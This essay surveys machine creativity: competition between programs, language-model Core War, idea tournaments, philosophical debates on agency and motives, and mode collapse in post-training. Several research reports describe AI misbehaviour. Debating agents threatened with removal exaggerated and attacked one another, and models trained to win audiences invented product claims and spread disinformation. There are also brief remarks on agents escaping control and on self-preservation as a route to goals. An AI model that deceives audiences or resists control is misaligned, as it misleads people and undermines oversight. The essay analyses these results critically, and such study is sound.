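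The stand-in also differs from human interest in its effects. Wu (2015) observes in *Computational Curiosity* that most learning programs are always ready to learn, while a person may lack the will even with plenty of opportunities. This constant readiness is an advantage for somebody who only wants the search to continue.

A program with only a stand-in for interest may or may not be a creative agent, but that doesn't affect whether a robot has found its way through the maze, or whether a design is new and works. To show that the products suffer, a critic would have to identify something that real interest contributes and the stand-in does not. The most plausible candidate is the ability to revise one's idea of what is worth trying. A person exploring the maze without its outer walls would probably soon see that wandering in the empty space was pointless and go back inside. Novelty search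 used the same measure of difference throughout each run, so it kept rewarding robots for stopping somewhere new outside.

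## Competition between programs as a way to search

When programs compete, the test each one faces can get harder as the search improves. Suppose one program hides in a simulated building and another looks for it. At first the hider can stand behind a door. Once the seeker learns to look behind doors, the hider has to find a better place, which the seeker then has to learn to check. The tests get harder without anyone designing them, whereas a fixed score measures every candidate the same way.

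Evolutionary biologists have a similar idea, called the Red Queen hypothesis, that a species has to keep adapting just to hold its place among other species that are adapting too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

### Parasites and game players

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra as one of the first environments in which programs competed with one another. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He put a short self-copying program into a simulated computer and let random errors change its descendants, which competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave the programs no score or goal, but those that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

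The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant. Others exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, they captured its processor time and used it to copy themselves.

The parasites reproduced in an original and effective way that was possible only because other programs existed. A test that ran each program by itself would have given a parasite the lowest possible score, since it couldn't copy itself on its own. Rivals can therefore create new opportunities as well as make an existing task harder.

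Researchers use competition more deliberately in game programs. In self-play, a program trains against itself or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength. (Gross's designers were most original when their odds were about even.) Self-play produced strong programs for checkers and backgammon, and later for Go, chess and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of Go. It later won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

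Self-play makes progress hard to measure, because a program wins about half its games against an equal copy whether both play well or badly. It can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock may switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, beating its previous version each time without becoming a better player.

### Digital Red Queen

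Core War, a programming game from 1984, is useful for studying these problems. Players write small programs called warriors, and a simulator puts them at random places in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. It then runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including those that hold an opponent's code, and a warrior crashes if it tries to run a cell that contains only data. Some warriors scatter data cells around the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

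In Digital Red Queen, a language model writes the warriors:

1. The search begins with one warrior, w₀.
2. In round t, the model writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. Each fights in an environment that contains the winners of all earlier rounds, w₀ to wₜ₋₁.
3. The warrior with the highest average fitness becomes wₜ and joins the list of opponents. The older warriors stay as they are.
4. The next round begins.

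Fitness depends on how long a warrior survives and how many others survive with it. For a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps,

fitness = Σ (N / T) × (1 if the warrior is alive, 0 if not) / (number of warriors alive)

where the sum runs over the steps. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

The researchers set this rule, which rewards survival and dominance. These sound like the aims of self-interested and competitive motives, but a warrior is only a few lines of code for copying itself or overwriting memory. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, did not take part in the battles or see their results. It received a manual for the programming language and an instruction to improve a program.

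As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors, keeping that opponent fixed throughout. A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average. Picking the best of eight attempts gave a set of warriors that together beat 22.1 per cent. With the searches, at least one evolved warrior could beat or draw with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 27.9 per cent of them, because the search had mostly adapted it to the weaknesses of the one opponent it evolved against.

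The main experiment had 96 runs with different starting warriors. To measure progress, the researchers tested the winner of each round against 317 human-written warriors that it had not trained against. They defined a warrior's generality as the share of these opponents it beat or drew with. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior trained only against the previous winner. One of the best warriors beat 80 per cent of the human-written ones and drew with another 4 per cent.

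The changing opponents may not fully explain the later warriors' success. Each round started from the earlier winners, so later warriors were the product of more search than those from the single-round baseline. But the baseline produced narrow specialists, so a longer search against one opponent probably would not have done as well.

### Stronger and more alike

The runs started from different warriors, but their winners became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described a warrior's behaviour by listing its fitness against each of the 317 human opponents, and the variation between runs in these lists fell over the rounds. The changes from one round to the next also became smaller, which was partly to be expected because one new opponent matters less when a warrior already faces many. The researchers had not expected separate runs to converge, and they suggest that the warriors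 were moving towards a single general-purpose behaviour.

Some of this convergence could come from how behaviour was measured. Two warriors that each beat 30 per cent of the opponents can have different results against as many as 60 per cent of them, because they may beat entirely different opponents. If each beats 90 per cent, their results can differ against at most 20 per cent, however different their tactics are. The trend was also weak. It appeared only in the combined results of many runs, and on the fitted curve complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

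The warriors' code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues represented the text of each program as a list of numbers, and these lists varied as much between runs at the end as at the beginning. They compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals. Competition made the warriors stronger and, at least by the study's measure, reduced the variety in how they fought, but not in how they were written.

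### Tournaments of ideas

The Core War simulator determines which program wins. A research idea can't be judged so directly until someone does the experiment, so some systems hold tournaments in which a language model judges pairs of ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Co-Scientist does this for scientific hypotheses. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others review them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, with a simulated debate between experts for the leading ones, and an evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the best. The new hypotheses don't replace the old ones and are ranked through the same comparisons.

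The ranking uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If idea A has rating R_A and idea B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and after the comparison

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − E_A)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start at 1200. Suppose one of them meets an idea rated 1400, and K is 32 (a common value in chess, used here for illustration). The difference is 200 points, so the newcomer's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 24 per cent. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the favourite loses the same number. If the favourite wins, only about 8 points change hands.

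The ideas competing in this procedure have no motives, even though the language of sport describes it well. Each idea is a piece of text with a number attached, and a "victory" is an entry in a table. Tournaments are useful because it is often easier to judge which of two ideas is better than to give either a mark out of ten. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system, uses Elo because pairwise comparisons can give a stable ranking without carefully calibrated scores. *EvoSci* (2026) uses a simpler tournament, in which an idea gets one point for each win over five rounds.

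Co-Scientist's ratings of its ideas rose, on average across 203 research goals, as it spent more time on a problem. Because the system assigned these ratings itself, they mainly show that its later ideas scored higher by its own criteria. Biomedical experts judged its output on 11 goals and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, more than they gave any of the three other models. Their average preference rank for it was 2.36 out of 4, where 1 is best. This was the best of the four, but only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

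Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues asked their system for existing drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, even in preclinical work. Experts chose three of the top suggestions for testing, and one, KIRA6, inhibited several kinds of leukaemia cell in a dish. This is a promising early result for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the tournament contributed.

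The quality of a tournament's results is also limited by the quality of its judge. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 when it had no access to a search engine, and 2.38 when it did.

### Telling agents to compete

Agents that can follow instructions can also be told to win. Putting them in a game may not be enough to make them compete. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate in non-zero-sum games with several rounds.

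*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents less opportunity to cooperate. In an ordinary debate, four leading models of 2025 worked on a question together over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told each agent that only one could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". The table compares the results and includes debates in which a fair judge commented on the answers after each round. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Factuality is the average rating of an answer's claims, with 1 for a true claim and 0.5 for a partly true one.

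| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threatened agents praised their own proposals extravagantly, used alarming language and attacked one another. They did this much more on the open questions, which had no correct answer to settle the argument. The fair judge reduced this behaviour and made the open answers more factual, but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the speculation that hard searches require.

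This experiment comes closer than any other here to giving agents self-interested and competitive motives, or at least instructions to act on them, and it made their work worse. It combined a threat to survival with a contest, so it can't show which one made the work worse. Ma and colleagues also didn't measure originality, and an inaccurate essay might still contain a new idea. The two kinds of debate used the same models, but the scores weren't adjusted for how much the agents wrote.

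*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured originality, but only for agents that cooperated. Five people rated ideas for problems such as plastic waste without knowing who had produced them, and the researchers multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a score. Human teams averaged 0.151, a single GPT-4.1 agent averaged 0.253, and the best arrangement of several GPT-4.1 agents averaged 0.298. The last figure slightly overstates how well teams of agents do, because it comes from the best of several arrangements.

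Teams of GPT-4.1 agents that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, less than a single agent. In the highest-scoring format for that model, at 0.308, new ideas were repeatedly proposed and compared with the existing ones. This made the ideas compete without requiring competition between agents. The differences between formats remained when Hu and colleagues controlled statistically for the number of tokens, so it is unlikely that the better formats scored higher simply because they used more computing.

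*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares competitive and cooperative scoring. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. An evolutionary search then improved the prompts that told the debaters how to argue. In one version, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates. In the other, a pair of prompts shared a rating that rose when the judge reached the right answer. The rules, pairings and number of rounds were the same in both.

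In 83 per cent of the conditions, prompts selected for winning lost less accuracy between the training questions and new ones, and they often did as well or better on the new questions. Many conditions used only three, five or ten training questions, which makes it easy to learn answers that don't generalise. The selection pressure changed, but the debaters argued against each other either way. The experiment measured reasoning about stories, so it doesn't show whether competition would also make ideas more original.

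A direct test would compare ideas from agents told to compete with ideas from agents told to cooperate, giving both groups the same computing power and using judges who don't know which group produced each idea. None of these experiments does that, and related ones suggest that competition could help or hurt. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes a simulated market in which competing agents both copied their rivals and tried to be different, and the quality of their products rose overall. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), researchers told an agent to make each of 100 product ideas bolder. They expected more variety, but the ideas became much more alike. Telling agents to outdo a rival could have the same effect if they all have the same notion of what is impressive.

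### Competing for an audience

A competitor can win without being right when the judge doesn't know the facts. In one of Reedi and colleagues' searches, prompts based on reasoning led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) stud ​ied this problem in models trained to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

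The model wrote competing pitches for a real product, and another language model chose between them while playing 20 customers with different personalities. The training program discarded the pitch that lost the majority vote and adjusted the model to make pitches like the winner more likely. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version. The table gives results for the method with comments. A gain of 5.9 means that the trained model won 55.9 per cent of the comparisons.

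| Task and model | Gain over 50% | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

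Training usually made the messages more popular and less honest, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The main exception was Llama on social media, whose posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The detail was new and probably helped to sell the case, but the model had made it up.

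The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, reported together in the paper's abstract, come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is also relative to a low starting point, as misrepresentation went from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches. The models were small, with eight billion weights each.

El and Zou attribute the dishonesty to competition, but they compare their trained models only with untrained ones. A model trained on customers' ratings of one pitch at a time might have learned to make up the claim about silicone too, since those customers couldn't have checked it either. The result also doesn't require a model that wants to beat anyone, because the training rule kept whatever the audience preferred, which was sometimes false.

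### When a rival is worth having

A rival would add little to a search for ways to multiply matrices, because the equations that a correct method must satisfy don't change. AlphaEvolve could improve its score without an opponent. A rival is more useful when success depends on what others do, as in Go, computer security or the market for logos, or when nobody can write a test that stays difficult. The outcome also has to depend on something that persuasion can't change, such as the rules of Go or the Core War simulator. A customer's choice doesn't meet that condition if it is based only on the sales pitch.

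Unlike a novelty reward, competition can also penalize useless differences. If Lehman and Stanley's robots had raced each other to the goal, one that wandered outside the maze would have lost to one that arrived. But early in the search, nearly every race in a hard maze would end with neither robot reaching the goal, which gives no reason to prefer either. Novelty search could still make progress at that stage.

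Competition works best when combined with another source of variety. Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites within each round, grouping warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. When all the candidates competed for a single place instead, the search got worse, especially in later rounds. Keeping old opponents also helped. Cycles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A fell by 77 per cent when new warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest.

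Using opponents that are not too similar may also help. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) had pairs of models share ideas before writing stories, biographies and haiku, and found less novelty when the two models represented information in similar ways. Those models were collaborating, so the result may not apply to opponents. If it does, self-play has a built-in weakness as a source of new ideas, because the program plays against a copy of itself.

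## The argument that a creative agent needs motives of its own

A person can accept that programs have generated new faces, found a faster way to multiply matrices and written strong Core War warriors, and still deny that any of those programs was creative. People who deny it usually say that the program had no reason of its own to do the work. They disagree about whether the missing reason is an interest in the task, an intention to make the thing, or a drive to survive.

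### Three gaps in AI agents

Franceschelli and Musolesi grant that an agent, unlike a language model on its own, can check its work and try again, and can take in what people or other agents have produced. But they think it still lacks intrinsic motivation, continual learning and intentionality.

An AI agent starts work only when something outside it gives it a task. People usually do creative work because it interests them, and Franceschelli and Musolesi cite Amabile's study of poets as evidence that interest also improves the results. They add that people tend to be more creative with problems they find themselves than with problems they are given.

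An agent can save notes or build new tools and use them later, but doing so doesn't change its model's weights. Painters, by contrast, are themselves changed by the pictures they make.

An agent also follows a routine that somebody programmed. It can write a refusal but can't choose to write nothing. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. They hold that a state is intentional only if whoever has it could in principle experience it consciously, and that people experience intrinsically motivated actions as their own. Intelligence may therefore be enough to do something creative, but on stricter philosophical definitions a system must also be sentient to be creative.

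Amabile's experiment showed that thinking about money and fame caused people to write worse poems, but not that creativity requires an interest in the work itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases that Gaut uses to show that creative people can have other motives. James Watson and Francis Crick wanted to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, Picasso and Matisse spurred each other on, and Paul MacCready invented a prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed money to pay his debts. The philosopher Matthew Kieran replies that such motives are compatible with minimal creativity, but that exemplary creativity, an especially admirable kind, requires valuing creativity for its own sake.

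It is also doubtful that creativity requires continual learning. A brain infection in 2007 left the American illustrator Lonni Sue Johnson almost unable to form new memories, yet she later returned to drawing and made many illustrated word puzzles. It would be odd to deny that any of these puzzles was creative because she couldn't remember making the one before it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi are not sure anyone should try to close all the gaps. They think curiosity rewards, which they call a synthetic version of interest, could help agents explore more strategies. A system with authentic interest might prefer a task that is useless to us, or far from what we asked for, and so escape human control. This could happen without selfishness or rivalry. An agent told to design a bridge might find knots more interesting, and could neglect the bridge without wanting to survive, gain resources or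 outdo anybody. So even if Franceschelli and Musolesi are right about what agents lack, an agent could acquire all of it without having any self-interested or competitive motive.

### Intention, responsibility and praise

Many philosophers care more about intention than about self-interest. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, hold that real creativity is an expression of agency, which is why people hesitate to call a program creative even when its pictures are beautiful. The main argument for this, as Pearson and colleagues explain, is that to call someone creative is to praise them, and people deserve praise only for things they are responsible for. On this view, people are responsible in that way only for what they do intentionally.

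In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard asks what such responsibility would involve. She had ChatGPT write a sonnet about cheese, and found it funny and recognisably a sonnet. On an account she takes from the philosopher Gary Watson, an action belongs to an agent in the relevant sense if it reveals what the agent stands for. The sonnet praises cheese warmly, but nobody would conclude that ChatGPT likes cheese. The philosopher Susan Wolf sets a stricter standard. She thinks our judgement of El Greco should change if we learned that astigmatism had kept him from noticing how elongated his figures were, because we would be praising him for something he couldn't see.

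Gaut's example of spilled paint is usually cited to support requiring intention, but a trained model's output is not accidental. Brainard agrees, but replies that something can be neither accidental nor intended, as when her houseplants grow towards the window. Pearson and colleagues think that something between accident and intention is enough. They build on a comparison by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. If someone has tuned a guitar to a chord, strumming it produces harmony, and this is not a fluke even if nobody intended that particular sound. But a guitar that only ever played one chord would hardly be creative, so Pearson and colleagues require an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. On their account, creativity does not require intention, but a stated intention is evidence of this ability, as are repeated success, what the system was built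 to do, and how it adapts when it meets an obstacle.

Gaut also argues that creativity is a disposition made up of ability and motivation, because we wouldn't call someone creative if they had the ability but never used it despite plenty of chances. This is probably the best reason for thinking that ability alone is not enough. A language model may be able to write a fine sonnet, but it writes nothing until a person or program prompts it. Still, a composer who writes only to commission is creative, so a creative agent can use its ability at someone else's request.

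If these arguments succeed, a creative agent must act on purpose and be answerable for what it makes. A nurse who thinks up a less painful way to change a dressing meets both conditions, and her purpose is to spare the patient pain.

### Curiosity

Brainard thinks AI also lacks curiosity. She starts from Gaut's principle that nobody can be creative in making something if they know beforehand exactly what they will make and how. Two carpenters might each build a dollhouse, one following a plan from a library book to the letter and the other starting with only a vague idea and trying things as she goes. Both dollhouses may be beautiful, but only the carpenter without a plan worked creatively, and Brainard says this carpenter also found something out by working that way. If creativity is an exercise of agency and always yields something like knowledge or understanding, it would be surprising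 if the agency and what it yields were unrelated. Brainard concludes that a creative agent must be motivated partly by wanting to find out.

In Brainard's example, the carpenter who follows the plan is working on a commission and wants only to produce a passable dollhouse. This uncreative carpenter has the more obvious self-interested motive. Brainard doesn't claim that working for money rules out creativity, but she gives no reason to think that it helps.

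The inference from learning something to wanting to learn it is doubtful. MacCready had to find out how a person could power an aircraft, and he says he became interested in the problem because he needed the prize to pay a debt. If wanting to know something as a means to an end counts as curiosity, an agent that runs a test because its task requires the answer may be curious too. If it doesn't count, MacCready's aircraft would not have been creative had debt been his only motive, which is hard to believe.

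Brainard's evidence about machines is also getting old. She discusses only models that were public in the summer of 2023, and she allows that a future artificial system might do what a brain can. One of her doubts was that GPT-4 couldn't reconsider its answers without prompting, but Franceschelli and Musolesi say that agents now evaluate their own output. She also reports that ChatGPT denied having preferences when she offered it a chance to show curiosity. That denial is weak evidence because post-training affects how a model describes itself.

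### Drives to survive

Brainard's deeper point is that what the carpenter learns matters to her, while nothing a model learns matters to it. Things may matter to people because they have lives to protect. In *The Main Path to Truly Creative AI*, Miessler (2026) says that the drives to survive, thrive and reproduce, and the fears that come with them, power human creativity. He thinks nothing drives AI to create, because it can't feel anything. He expects progress in AI creativity to depend on putting systems in situations where they behave as if they cared.

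Miessler offers this as an opinion and cites no experiments. He may be right about people, but their reasons for doing something needn't apply to everything that does it. People learn arithmetic partly to avoid being cheated, for example, while a pocket calculator adds without that motive. His suggestion about AI agents acting as if they cared is easier to test. In the closest experiment so far, Ma and colleagues threatened debating agents with removal. The agents' answers became less accurate, but the researchers didn't measure how original they were. Miessler also has moral doubts about his proposal, since anyone who makes a creature that suffers when it fails takes on some responsibility for its suffering.

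De Jaegher argues in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* that AI lacks something more basic than feelings, namely life. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a well-known account of why being alive might matter. A living thing has to keep taking in matter from its surroundings to go on existing, so food, warmth and danger are good or bad for it even if it never thinks about them. A stored program doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. If only a being with its own existence at stake can care about anything, then curiosity does depend on self-interest after all.

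Jonas's argument is the best one for connecting creativity to self-interest, but it concerns where the capacity to care comes from. People skip meals to finish paintings, and some have risked prison for a book. They may be able to care about painting only because they are living things with needs, but they don't paint to meet those needs. If Jonas's argument is right, a creative agent has to be alive, or very like a living thing. It doesn't follow that the agent must want to compete, since a creature with no rivals also has to eat.

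### Choosing one's own aims

Miessler thinks the pain of failure makes people ingenious, but the physicist David Deutsch thinks ruling a mind by reward and punishment makes it stop inventing. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think about anything people can, must choose its own aims. He follows Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them. They have no rule for identifying the true explanation in advance, so their search has no fixed target. Aims are also ideas, which a thinker invents and revises along the way.

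Deutsch says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to its goal. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, prefer an interesting move to a winning one, or invent another game. Deutsch concludes that nobody will create such a mind by training it to meet a testable objective. His main evidence comes from prehistory, when he believes societies trained their children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years.

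David Deutsch says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He also accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A future model would convince him that it had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

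The standard reply to claims like Deutsch's is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is a machine that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible. It might invent new alloys and new branches of physics, and choose its own problems along the way, without ever choosing its final goal. If such a machine is possible, a system can be highly creative with an aim that somebody else gave it. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones training will produce.

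Deutsch mentions the paper clips himself, and says that the more a person's creativity is forced into a single obsessive channel, the worse they get at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. By that reasoning, a machine with one unchangeable goal would get stuck long before it turned the planet into paper clips. An example from chemistry makes this more plausible. Suppose that in 1750 somebody had built a machine whose fixed goal was to collect pure phlogiston, the substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the machine would have had to give up its goal to achieve anything useful, as chemists gave up phlogiston after Antoine Lavoisier's work on oxygen. A goal stated in today's concepts may rest on a similar mistake.

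A defender of Bostrom can answer that the machine only needed a more general goal, such as explaining fire, which would have survived the change in chemistry. Nobody has shown whether every good revision of an aim serves some broader, fixed aim. Deutsch's history doesn't settle the question, because small populations may also explain why prehistoric people invented so little, although he thinks population was never the biggest factor. The people he describes also obeyed under threat, while Bostrom's machine pursues a goal it already has.

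Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments give Deutsch some support, since robots rewarded for getting closer to the goal nearly always failed in the hard maze. But the successful robots hadn't chosen their own aims either, because an engineer had replaced that score with a different one.

### Domination and natural selection

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, and he finds the separation reassuring. He argues that the two come together in people because natural selection, a competitive process, produced our species. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. They argue that our ancestors evolved a drive to dominate because dominant animals left more offspring,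 and that AI systems have no such history.

All three were answering the fear that machines will take over, not writing about creativity. But if they are right, the wish to win comes from the way people evolved, and a machine could be intelligent without it. Anyone who thinks creativity needs such a drive, even if intelligence doesn't, would have to say what the drive adds.

The argument depends on how a system came about, so it leaves open the case of systems produced by selection. The programs in Tierra, for example, evolved. Developers also keep some language models and drop others, which is a looser kind of selection. Whether selection favours self-preservation depends on what it rewards. A system might also try to stay running without an inherited drive to do so because, as Bostrom points out, an agent is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it continues to exist.

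### Tools, teams and tests

Some of these disputes don't matter if the creativity doesn't belong to the machine. Allison Parrish, a poet who writes programs that produce poems, regards the programs as tools. Brainard quotes her as saying that her books are by her alone, just as a Jackson Pollock painting is by Pollock, not by Pollock and a paint can. Respondents to a survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also overwhelmingly called artificial systems tools.

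Others divide the credit among the programmers, the people who chose the training data, whoever wrote the prompt and the machines they used. Pearson and colleagues object that none of these people can accurately picture what the system will make. That may be the wrong test, since a creative person can't fully foresee the result either, by Gaut's principle.

If creativity belongs to a whole group of people and machines, the group may have competitive motives even if the model has none. For example, OpenAI was part of the group that did the mathematics, and its wish not to fall behind Anthropic reportedly helped determine which problems its model tried.

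The disagreement between Brainard and people who judge only products is largely about the meaning of "creative". She grants that AI can create new and valuable things, and denies only that it is creative in the sense that people prize in one another. Both sides expect the same work from AI. Pearson and colleagues defend their broader use of the word partly with phrase counts showing that "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. They admit that some of those books may use the phrase to deny that AI can be creative. The choice of word can still affect who gets praise and credit.

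Consciousness is harder to classify. Whether a system is conscious is presumably a matter of fact, but Franceschelli and Musolesi don't identify anything that a conscious agent would make and an unconscious one couldn't. Other proposed conditions suggest differences that an experimenter could look for.

| Proposed condition | What a system that meets it should do |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | take free information that its task doesn't require |
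| Continual learning | build on its earlier work without needing to reread it |
| Freedom to choose aims | replace a goal that turns out to rest on a mistake |
| A drive to survive | do more original work when its survival is at stake |

Brainard takes the test for curiosity from the philosopher Lani Watson, who says that we shouldn't call someone curious about a thing if they turn down free information about it. If an AI system turned down such information, that would be evidence that it isn't curious. Accepting the information would be weaker evidence that it is, because developers may have trained it to gather whatever it can.

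An experimenter could test whether an agent can choose its own aims by telling it to collect phlogiston in a simulated laboratory. If the agent reported that there was no such substance and began to study burning instead, it would have changed the goal it was given. Deutsch could take this as a small sign of independent thought. Bostrom could reply that the agent had kept a more general goal, such as being useful to whoever gave the instruction. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to see whether the agent still studied burning when this was no use to anyone.

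## How training for predictable behaviour narrows output

Companies that sell chatbots want them to predictably answer questions, stay polite and refuse to help with crimes. Post-training produces much of this behaviour, but it also tends to make a model's answers to open-ended questions more alike. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse", and usually call a post-trained model an "aligned" model.

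West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers covered the range fairly evenly, although 7 was already the most common. Meta's aligned version answered 7 most of the time.

Habits like this make models perform worse in games. In West and Potts's version of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and a program searched the place the model was most likely to pick. A player who chose at random, with every place equally likely, would escape about 85 per cent of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5 per cent of the time, and Meta's aligned version 31 per cent. The base models also did best at rock-paper-scissors.

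West and Potts then held four small poetry contests, in which people compared short poems by a base model and two aligned models. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one, and its poem was the favourite only once. Originality had almost no relation to preference (a correlation of –0.08). Developers who train models on people's preferences may therefore be selecting for pleasant poems over original ones. But four contests are a small sample, and most of the base model's poems ranked low on preference, so the original poems weren't necessarily good.

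### What reward training aims for

Reward training without any restraint can push a model towards gibberish that happens to fool the evaluator. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The training program then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved:

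KL = Σ new(y) × log [new(y) / reference(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and it is zero if no probability has changed.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what a model would look like if this training succeeded completely. The best possible result has a known formula:

new(y) = reference(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

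Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

new(A) / new(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] × exp[(R(A) − R(B)) / β]

Suppose a model offers each of two poster slogans half the time, and the evaluator scores one 0.8 and the other 0.7. If β is 0.02, the higher-scoring slogan becomes about 148 times as probable as the other, since exp(0.1 / 0.02) = exp(5) ≈ 148. The table shows the result for several values of β.

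| β | Slogan scored 0.8 | Slogan scored 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

The penalty does little to prevent this when β is small. Always giving the better slogan would raise the average reward by 0.05. The divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69, so with β at 0.02 the penalty would be only 0.014. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a barely noticeable preference for one slogan almost eliminates the other.

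A second cause of collapse appears when several answers are equally good. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another correct answer 2 per cent, and wrong answers the rest. The reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a small β, the wrong answers practically disappear, and the two correct ones rise to about 94 and 6 per cent. The first is still 15 times as probable as the second, whatever the value of β, because their rewards are the same.

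Actual training can narrow answers even more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to answer either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. The formula would keep the two answers in their original proportions, yet all except one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A real network may be unable to drop every wrong answer while keeping the right ones in their original proportions. When β is small, training then favours any version of the model that is right slightly more often, even if it keeps repeating one safe answer.

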